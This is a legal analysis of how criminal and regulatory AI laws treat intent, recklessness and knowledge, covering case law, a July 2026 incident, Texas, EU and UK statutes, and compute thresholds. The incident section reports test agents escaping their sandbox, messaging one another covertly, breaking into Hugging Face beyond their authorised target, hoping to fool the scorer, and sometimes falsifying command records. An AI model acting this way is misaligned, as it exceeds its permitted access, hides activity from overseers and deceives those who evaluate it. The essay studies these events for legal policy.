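English courts sometimes treat foresight of a near-certain result as intention. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. In his appeal in 1998, the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended a result he did not want only if the result was virtually certain and he realised this. The trial judge had told the jury that a "substantial risk" was enough, so the Lords replaced Woollin's murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

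Few forecasts of what a new model will do reach the virtual certainty that the Woollin test requires. The developer most likely to meet the test is one repeating a method that has already produced the dangerous ability, perhaps with more compute. A developer trying something new can nearly always point to real doubt about the result. The doubt would be greater if the statute named superintelligence instead of a specific skill, because nobody has built a superintelligent system and researchers disagree about what would produce one.

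Wilful blindness covers people who arrange not to know. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company copied a French rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The requirement of deliberate steps makes this test narrower than the Model Penal Code's, which requires only awareness of the high probability. Under *Global-Tech*, a laboratory could be wilfully blind if it cancelled a scheduled test because it feared the answer, but not if it had never thought of the test.

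The doctrine also works better late in a project than early. An executive can avoid learning what a finished model can do, but before training starts, that fact doesn't exist yet. The question then is how much risk the executive knowingly took, which is a matter of recklessness.

| What happened at Developer C | Purpose | Near-certain foresight | Wilful blindness | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
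| Managers accepted a forecast that the ability was virtually certain, and trained the model | Not guilty | Guilty | Unnecessary, since they knew | Guilty |
| Managers read a forecast of a one-in-three chance, and trained the model | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if the risk was unjustifiable |
| Managers strongly suspected that the finished model had the ability, cancelled the test and released it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty, if the risk was unjustifiable |
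| One researcher foresaw the ability, but the warning never reached anyone who made decisions | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |

The second row is probably the most realistic, and only recklessness covers it. Much of the trial would be about whether the risk was "unjustifiable". C would argue that its assistant helps doctors and programmers, that rivals were about to build the same thing, and that it kept the model on secure computers. Jurors would have to decide whether those reasons justified a one-in-three chance of creating a weapon.

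The last row shows the limits of collective knowledge. A court could attribute the researcher's forecast to the company, as the Boston court attributed the tellers' knowledge to the bank. But recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk. At C, the researcher knew of the risk but did not disregard it, and the people who went ahead had never heard of it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, something close to C's situation happened at OpenAI. The company was testing how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was an internal research model. Copies of the models, working as agents, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents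 ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents' instructions told them to attack each target through one specified flaw, but many had tasks that could not be solved that way. They looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 agents, all supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. Most hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. It did not, so they could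 have cheated successfully without attacking Hugging Face.

Neither report identifies a human who wanted any of this. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", so purpose is the easiest mental element to rule out. The company deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it deliberately tested hacking ability, but wanting those things is different from wanting a break-in at Hugging Face. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is also a poor fit because it applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation.

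The other mental elements depend on what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack. By its own account the company had several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June responders traced an alert to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required.
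- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, and over two days the company removed shared credentials and blocked the routes it knew about.
- On 7 July the tests resumed. The next day agents reached the internet again, using a different flaw that nobody had known about.

Nothing in this record suggests that anyone thought a break-in at another company was virtually certain, so the Woollin test would not be met. Wilful blindness also looks hard to prove, because it requires deliberately avoiding knowledge, and staff investigated the alerts and repaired what they found. Failing to pass on a warning does not meet that requirement.

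Recklessness is harder to dismiss, and a prosecutor would focus on the decision to restart. The company's employees, taken together, knew that agents had got online in May, had used Artifactory as a route into the network in June and had seized control of it by July. The defence would reply that the repairs show the company took the danger seriously, and would cite OpenAI's statement that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for incident response. If that statement is accurate, the case resembles the last row of the table. The American attribution rule would let the prosecutor rely on the on-call staff, but they are culpable only if they saw a serious risk to outsiders and accepted it. The report does not explain why they thought the test could continue.

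The company also held evidence that nobody had read before the attack. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings for unauthorised routes during training, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. Under the Bank of New England doctrine, a company is treated as knowing the sum of what its employees know. Courts would have to go further to hold that a company knows whatever its logs contain. Prosecutors will have a reason to ask them to do so, because laboratories keep more records than people can read.

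A negligence case would be much easier to bring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, though only "with the benefit of hindsight". It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Under strict liability, the only question would be whether the break-in happened.

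These conclusions rest on little evidence about the people involved. OpenAI wrote one of the reports. By agreement, the METR investigation did not cover the company's response or the events in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from what they note, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions. They studied the agents' reasoning but not the staff's, and a criminal investigator would want the messages that the people who approved the restart sent each other.

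### Intent in the system itself

There is far better evidence of what the agents were thinking, or at least of what they wrote while working. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read suggest that the agents did consider their work cheating, contrary to an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested that they may not have. One agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server", which did not include Hugging Face. Another recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If a human contractor had written those notes, a prosecutor would have little trouble proving intentional, unauthorised access.

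The notes are imperfect evidence of intent, though. The investigators relied on AI agents for much of their reading and found them often unreliable. In about seven per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of commands, mostly in small experiments. A model's written reasoning may also give an incomplete account of what produced its behaviour. The agents also behaved differently from one another. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious, while another kept using stolen credentials but decided against rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

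Lawyers disagree about what to do with such evidence. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense and that companies should not gain immunity by using them. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained or deployed the program behaved reasonably. They reason that subjective tests exist largely to protect human liberty, for example by ensuring that people don't hold back from speaking for fear that an honest mistake will send them to prison. Programs don't need this protection because they have no liberty to lose and feel no such fear.

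The argument is persuasive for its examples, defamation and copyright, which usually end in damages. It is weaker for a criminal ban, because the defendant would be a human developer, who does have liberty to lose and can be frightened out of useful work. Replacing recklessness with reasonableness in a criminal ban would allow developers to be imprisoned for carelessness. Reasonable care is also the wrong test for a legislature that wants no superintelligence at all, since a company could build one very carefully. An objective standard also still needs a defendant, and Shruti Rajagopalan objects, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a position to bear responsibility. OpenAI did link its own agents to the July break-in, but only on 20 July, a week after it ended. A model that strangers have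 copied and modified could be much harder to trace to anyone.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, so whether machines "really" have intentions is irrelevant. They cite a Virginia case in which the court enforced a man's contract to sell his farm, though he claimed to have been joking, because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable buyer that he was serious. They also point out that courts convict companies even though companies have no minds. They conclude that courts should decide, for each legal purpose, whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and then attribute it to the humans or companies behind the system. The system would not become a legal person.

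Gervais and Nay accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial", which is a bit unfair, since Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions where necessary. They differ over what should follow once a court has done so, and the July attack shows why this matters. If a court treated the agents' conduct as intentional and attributed it to OpenAI as it would an employee's, the company would be guilty of deliberate hacking that no human there is known to have wanted. The instruction to use only the specified flaw would not help, just as the managers' instructions did not help Hilton. This would be strict liability, even if the court called it intent. The farm case doesn't justify that, because the court there was protecting a buyer who had relied on the seller's words. A criminal court may infer intent from conduct, but a defendant can normally answer that he had none. Gervais and Nay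 do appear to see the danger, as they warn against collapsing culpability into strict liability and recommend only a targeted use of endangerment and recklessness offences in criminal law.

Albert and Brown (2024), a corporate privacy officer and a deputy attorney general of Nevada, take the most pessimistic view. In *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, they regard machine judgments that go beyond a system's original programming as unintended by its creators. They argue that intent and causation do not work for regulating such judgments, and that existing tort and criminal law would control them too much or too little. They would prohibit certain high-risk judgments, regulate the rest according to risk and require human oversight.

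Their diagnosis fits the intrusion quite well if "intent" means purpose. But a result can be foreseen without being intended, and recklessness exists to cover such cases. A prohibition also doesn't avoid the question of mental elements, since the legislature would still have to say whether an operator is guilty when its system makes a forbidden judgment that the operator could not have predicted. Human oversight is also difficult. In July the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Humans had already looked at a related problem on 27 June and let the test continue.

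*Law-Following AI* (2025) instead proposes designing agents to obey human laws. The July transcripts suggest that teaching agents what is forbidden would not be enough, because many of the agents in them recognised the limit and ignored it.

Britain's failure-to-prevent offence could provide a way to avoid the dispute over intent. It would not currently apply to an AI agent, because it requires a fraud by an associated *person*. But a legislature could write a version for AI that makes a company guilty if a system it runs does something that would be a serious crime for a human, unless the company had taken reasonable precautions. A court considering the July attack would then ask whether it was reasonable to restart the tests on 7 July with the known flaws repaired, and would not need to decide what the agents intended. The offence would still not cover a model that has dangerous abilities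 but has not yet used them.

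## AI laws that already turn on purpose or intent

Since January 2026, Texas has had an AI law based almost entirely on intent. *H.B. No. 149*, usually called the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, applies to almost any company that does business in the state. But it forbids only a short list of practices, and nearly all of them are illegal only if done intentionally.

### What the Texas Act forbids

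| What the Act forbids | Whom it binds | Necessary state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Anyone | Intentionally aiming to do so |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour, with unfair or unlawful results | Government bodies | Intent to assign the score |
| Identifying people from biometric data or collected images without consent, where this infringes their rights | Government bodies | Purpose of identifying a specific person |
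| Infringing rights under the US Constitution | Anyone | "Sole intent" to infringe them |
| Discriminating unlawfully against a protected class | Anyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate |
| Producing child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone | "Sole intent" to produce them |
| Holding sexual text conversations while imitating a child | Anyone | Intentionally developing or distributing such a system |

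The main exception is a duty of disclosure. A government agency must tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI system, even if this is obvious, and its reasons for staying silent don't matter.

"Sole intent" is harder to prove than ordinary purpose, because any second aim is a possible defence. A company whose app undresses people in photographs could add a feature for trying on swimwear and say that it meant to serve both markets. A judge might dismiss the swimwear feature as a sham, but the state would have to prove this. The clause on constitutional rights is even narrower, since the Constitution mostly restrains governments, and it is hard to think of a company that would build software solely to violate it.

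Under the Act's clause on discrimination, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to show an intent to discriminate. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than others, whatever the reason. If an employer's software rejected women twice as often as equally qualified men, the state could use that figure in court, but it would also need other evidence of intent, such as an instruction to the engineers or a decision to keep using the software after an audit revealed the problem.

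An employer might not violate the Texas Act even if it keeps using software that it knows disadvantages women. In 1979 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for government jobs, although legislators knew that nearly all the beneficiaries would be men. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If Texas judges follow that reasoning, an employer that keeps such software because it is cheap has not broken the Act. As Mondaq's *Texas' AI Law Is Now In Effect* (2026) points out, the employer might still be liable under federal employment law, which allows claims based on unequal outcomes.

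Texas had considered an effects test. An early draft, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful differential "treatment or impact". Mondaq reports that businesses objected to the first bill, which also required impact assessments, and that it never left committee. Its successor became law and mostly doesn't cover accidental harm, although the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of it cites testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently" perpetuate bias or make harmful mistakes.

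### Enforcement so far

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act. After receiving a complaint through an official website, he can demand descriptions of the system's purpose, intended use and known limitations, along with other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. This material could help him prove intent, as compulsory declarations about training runs would.

He must then notify the company and wait 60 days. If it fixes the violation, changes its policies where necessary and confirms this in writing, he can't sue. The procedure makes sense for a faulty product, but it is strange for deliberate wrongdoing. A fraudster can't normally avoid a lawsuit by returning the money within two months and promising not to do it again. A company that does not fix the violation faces a civil penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have fixed, or $80,000 to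 $200,000 for each it could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the conduct continues.

Under the Act, a company is not liable merely because someone else put its system to a prohibited use, and it has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing. That defence partly solves a problem with intent-based laws, which can make companies afraid to look for dangerous abilities. The attorney general also cannot collect a penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. So although the Act forbids *developing* certain systems, it does little to deter a company from building one and keeping it in the laboratory, which is the conduct a ban on superintelligence would target.

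*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported in June that the state had sued nobody under the Act and collected no penalties. Mondaq noted at about the same time that the complaint website was not yet running.

Texas did bring a major AI case on 23 October 2026, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. But he relied on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law protecting children online, according to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*. The Deceptive Trade Practices Act allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that Paxton also wants an order to stop ChatGPT giving tips on suicide and violence, and a court-appointed expert to approve new models.

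Paxton's announcement, reprinted in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), alleges that chatbots have encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and helped mass shooters. The first prohibition in Texas's AI Act covers encouraging suicide and violence, but to use it the state would have to prove that OpenAI intentionally aimed at those results. The announcement accuses the company only of carelessness and of knowing about the dangers. Under the deceptive-trade law, the state can argue that OpenAI called its product safe when it wasn't, and many such claims don't require proof that the seller meant to mislead anyone.

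The intent requirement may not be the only reason Paxton chose the deceptive-trade law. He may have picked it because his staff know it best. KSAT's *Big Tech finds a foe in Texas’ robust consumer protection laws* (2026) reports that he frequently uses that law and that his office has filed at least two dozen suits against large technology companies in five years.

The case for the Texas approach is that developers should not be held liable for accidents or for what strangers do with their products. A small company can read the list of prohibitions and be fairly confident that it isn't violating any. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, predicted that the Act would expose many companies to state review but few to punishment, which is reasonable if the state mainly wants information.

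The objection to the Act is that it leaves out most of the harm that originally worried people and makes the rest hard to prove. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* adds that Texas already prohibited intentional discrimination, so even the Act's clause on it changed little. These gaps are tolerable in Texas because people harmed by accident can often use federal discrimination law or sue for negligence. A ban on superintelligence written in the same way would not cover Developer C, who never wanted a dangerous model, and later lawsuits could not make up for that.

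### How "or the effect" entered European law

The EU's ban on manipulative AI originally depended on intent. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have prohibited systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The preamble referred to an "intention" to distort behaviour, and said this intention should not be presumed if the distortion came from outside factors that the provider could not control.

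Under a ban that requires intent, a company whose app keeps distressed teenagers scrolling all night can say that it wanted advertising revenue and never aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. By December 2022 the Council, which represents the member governments, had changed the wording to cover systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. The European Parliament adopted similar words the next year. It also wanted to cover openly manipulative or deceptive techniques, because a ban on subliminal ones alone would have missed most manipulation.

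Article 5(1)(a) of the final Act, which has applied since February 2025, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour. Regulators must also show that:

- the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision;
- it led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made; and
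- this caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 mostly prevent the word "purposefully" from bringing back the intent test, by basing the test on what the technique is designed to do or objectively tends to do. The guidelines state that a system may learn to manipulate people from its training data, or because manipulation earned good ratings during training, without anyone at the company intending it.

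One example in the guidelines is a wellbeing chatbot designed to encourage healthy living. If it exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water, and someone has a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the provider did not intend any of this. The provider would not be liable under the Texas Act. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "purposefully" more strictly.

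Adding "effect" means regulators no longer need emails showing what managers wanted, but they still need evidence that the system changed people's decisions. A user who exercised too hard, for example, might have done so without the manipulative messages. A regulator with usage data could compare users who saw the messages with users who did not, but there is no such comparison group if the company sends everyone the same messages.

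State of mind still affects the punishment. Breaking Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when setting the fine. This seems a sensible use of intent, because authorities can stop a harmful system without first determining what its makers intended. A law that sends people to prison would also have to consider the defendant's state of mind when deciding guilt.

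### Tools for making abuse images

Legislators in Texas, the EU and the UK have all recently restricted AI tools that make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. They faced the same difficulty, which is that a good general-purpose image generator can often produce such pictures unless its maker prevents it. Their tests differ considerably:

| Law | What makes a tool illegal | Role of the maker's actual purpose |
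|---|---|---|
| Texas Act | Its maker's sole intent was to produce the images | Decisive |
| EU AI Act | This is its intended purpose, or the images are a foreseeable result and safeguards are inadequate | Unnecessary if safeguards are inadequate |
| UK offence on child abuse images | Somebody made or adapted it for that use | Probably decisive |
| UK offence on intimate images | A reasonable person would think that the maker or supplier meant it for that use | Evidence only |

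The Commission's original plan did not include the EU ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Council and the Parliament each added a version of it to a bill amending the AI Act. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

The enacted wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, gives regulators two ways to prove a case against a provider. They can show that making the images is the system's intended purpose, as with an app that advertises undressing people. Or, whatever the system's purpose, they can show both that its design, training, capabilities or features make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and that the provider lacks reasonable and adequate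 safeguards. A capable model with good filters is therefore legal under the second test.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The required standard will therefore rise as filters improve, without an amendment to the law, but a provider can't look up in advance exactly how good its filters must be.

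The preamble also says that the ban does not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make images, but applies when they put a system on the market or into service. For deployers, the people and organisations that use a system, the test is purpose alone. Someone who tricks a well-protected model into making the images breaks the law, while a shop that uses a badly protected model for product photographs does not, even if the model produces a forbidden image by accident. This division makes sense because the provider can build filters, which the shop usually can't do.

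The UK's two offences are criminal rather than regulatory. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing", which can be a program, file or service, for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A general image model that can produce such images was not obviously made for that use, but a version retrained on abuse images was.

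Parliament has shifted part of the burden of proof to people accused of possessing or supplying such a tool. The prosecution must prove what the tool is for, but the accused have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. The section had not come into force by late July 2026.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, covers making or supplying tools for creating fake intimate images, and goes further towards an objective test. A tool counts as made "for use" in creating such images if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was. A developer who sincerely saw his program as an art tool can therefore be guilty if a reasonable person would conclude otherwise from its name, advertising and default settings. He has a defence if he proves he took all reasonable steps to stop people using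 it without the subject's consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

Laws like these can accidentally forbid safety testing, because testers must try to make a model do what the law prohibits. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power for ministers to let suitable organisations possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing. The EU preamble likewise exempts legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material, where national law provides a defence. A ban on dangerous AI abilities would need a similar exception, because the people testing for those abilities would otherwise be the easiest to convict.

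The second EU test and section 99 are the most useful templates so far for an AI ban, since they cover Developer C without also covering everyone whose model turns out to be capable of harm. But they rely on everybody being able to recognise an image generator's forbidden output, and on the product remaining useful when a filter blocks that output. With superintelligence, the ability itself may be the danger, and a regulator would have little idea which safeguards would be adequate.

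### Video recorders, file sharing and broadband

American judges have spent decades on the same problem in copyright. People who copy films and music illegally are often too numerous to be worth suing, so studios and record companies sue whoever supplied the tool. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that the copyright statute has no specific framework for this "contributory" liability. Judges created the rules themselves, often borrowing from patent law.

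Universal and Disney sued Sony because its customers used the Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling a copying machine is lawful if the machine is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because most people used it to record a programme and watch it later, which the majority considered fair use.

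Like a capability threshold for AI, the Sony test depends on what a product can do. But under Sony, one substantial harmless use is enough to make a product legal, even if the product also has a dangerous ability that would make it illegal under a capability threshold. Any general-purpose AI model would easily pass the Sony test.

Twenty-one years later the Court heard a case against Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing software. A statistician working for the studios estimated that nearly 90 per cent of the files on offer were copyrighted. The lower courts had cleared both companies because people could also use the software legally, for instance to share works whose copyright had expired.

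All nine justices rejected that result and held that a company that distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement is liable, even if the product has other uses. The companies had courted former users of Napster, a service that had lost a copyright case. They had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income grew as more people used the software. The Court added that the missing filter would not have been enough to make them liable without other evidence of intent.

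The justices split on whether the software passed the Sony test, which concerned its capability. Three thought the evidence of lawful use was too weak, three thought it was strong enough, and three joined neither group. But they ruled unanimously on intent. Grokster was an easy case for intent, though, because the companies had left so much evidence of it. A more careful company could have offered the same software without trying to attract Napster's users.

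In March 2026, in a case against the internet provider Cox Communications, the Supreme Court ruled on whether a company is liable for infringement it knows about but does not encourage. According to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), a monitoring firm working for Sony Music sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of suspected piracy in about two years. Cox disconnected very few of those customers, and one of its managers had written an email cursing the copyright statute. In 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court later set the award aside but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the piracy.

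The Supreme Court reversed that finding. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes its holding that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". To prove intent, a plaintiff must show either that the provider actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that its service was "tailored to infringement", which Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Resets Meaning of Contributory Liability in Copyright Cases* explains as having no substantial lawful use. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices, while Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the outcome.

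The outcome in *Cox* depended on the choice between purpose and knowledge. After 163,000 notices, the company clearly knew that some customers were infringing copyright, so a knowledge test would have made it liable. It avoided liability because it did not want them to infringe and would have earned the same subscription fees if they had stopped. An AI developer could make the same argument about customers who misuse its model, even after thousands of warnings.

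For broadband this is probably the right answer, since Cox's main remedy was to cut off a whole household's internet because one person had downloaded songs. The argument is weaker for AI, because a developer running its own chatbot can often block one kind of request and leave the rest alone. The EU's ban on image tools reflects this by allowing missing safeguards to decide a case, whereas under Grokster they are at most supporting evidence.

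### A shield that depends on state of mind

The laws discussed so far use intent to define a violation, but an Illinois bill would use it to limit developers' liability. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. As introduced, it would protect the developer of a "frontier model" from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and has published two safety documents.

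Eligibility for the shield depends on a measured quantity, because it covers only frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A critical harm must kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It must also result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

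Suppose a terrorist uses a frontier model to design a pathogen that kills 200 people, and the victims' families sue the developer. In an ordinary negligence case, they would have to show that a careful developer would have prevented this, for example by running a standard test that this one skipped. Under the bill, that would not be enough if the developer had published its documents and followed them. The families would have to win on recklessness, perhaps with evidence that managers had read a warning about pathogens and released the model anyway. The bill does not settle which side has to prove the developer's state of mind, which could decide a case that depends on internal messages.

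The first document is a safety protocol describing how the developer tests for serious risks, which thresholds it uses and what it may do if a model reaches them. The developer must have followed this protocol before releasing the model. The second document is a report summarising the results. The developer chooses its own thresholds, so a company that made modest promises could keep the shield more easily than one that made ambitious promises and sometimes broke them. A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee that the new model's abilities or risks will differ materially from those of a model it has already evaluated in a similar way.

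Another clause could weaken the test of recklessness. A developer counts as complying with the whole subsection if it has written a similar protocol and either accepts the EU's safety requirements for AI models or makes a suitable testing agreement with a federal agency. That subsection contains both the condition about intent and recklessness and the duty to publish. Read literally, the clause might protect even a reckless developer that had signed such an agreement. A court would probably limit the clause to the publishing duties, as the bill's official synopsis suggests, but the clause would be easy to redraft.

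The bill handles the AI system's own intentions more neatly. When a model acts on its own, a court would ask whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, without having to decide whether the model intended anything. The court would then consider the developer's state of mind separately. This separation would help in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face, but that attack was probably too small to count as a critical harm, so the bill would leave OpenAI's liability for it unchanged.

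Oddly, the shield could protect a developer from a negligence suit if its carelessness killed 200 people, but not if it injured 50. Supporters could reply that a single claim on the larger scale might bankrupt a company, and that this threat might stop careful developers from releasing useful models. But the shield would apply to the disasters that a company has most reason to prevent, and it would remove the compensation claims that give the company a financial reason to be careful.

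## Compute thresholds

The Illinois liability bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which developers could claim its liability shield. Safety laws in California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold, and the EU's uses 10²⁵. All these laws impose duties on developers above the threshold, such as publishing a safety plan, but none prohibits training a model because of its size.

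### Estimating training compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. This gives a simple estimate:

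training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than 40% of California's.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

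Investigators can also estimate compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, the Llama run would take about 20 weeks on 10,000 chips. In practice it would take at least twice as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Someone with the cloud provider's records could make this estimate and compare it with the figure the developer declared.

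The two methods should roughly agree, but the law still has to say which operations count. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent to the compute total and developers repeat it constantly. That figure is out of date, since *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that training after the main run takes 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and notes that many observers expect the share to rise.

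They also list cases that a definition would have to settle, such as whether to count operations lost when a run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, whether to count an experimental technique that failed to improve the model, and whether every conversation is part of training if a model keeps learning after release. Counting all of a model's operations would give odd results. Answering users takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a popular model of Llama's size producing a trillion tokens a day would use 10²⁶ operations in about four months from use alone.

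Heim and Koessler think that the exact method of measuring compute is not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so a difference of a few per cent hardly matters. This is reasonable when crossing the threshold means extra paperwork, because few developers will redesign a run to avoid that. If crossing it were banned, every ambitious developer would plan its runs to finish just below the threshold, and whether someone had committed a crime could depend on whether a crashed run counted towards the total.

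### What developers must do above the line

| Law | Line | Duties above the line | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, for general-purpose models | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 |
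| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days. With revenue above $500 million: also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation, for the larger developers only | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours. With revenue above $500 million: also file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
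| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Report incidents within 72 hours. With revenue above $500 million: also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests to the federal government | None in the order itself | President Biden signed it in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

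The EU presumes that a general-purpose model is unusually capable once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission does not have to prove it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can submit arguments that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds these arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk, and the provider can ask for a reassessment, normally no sooner than six months later.

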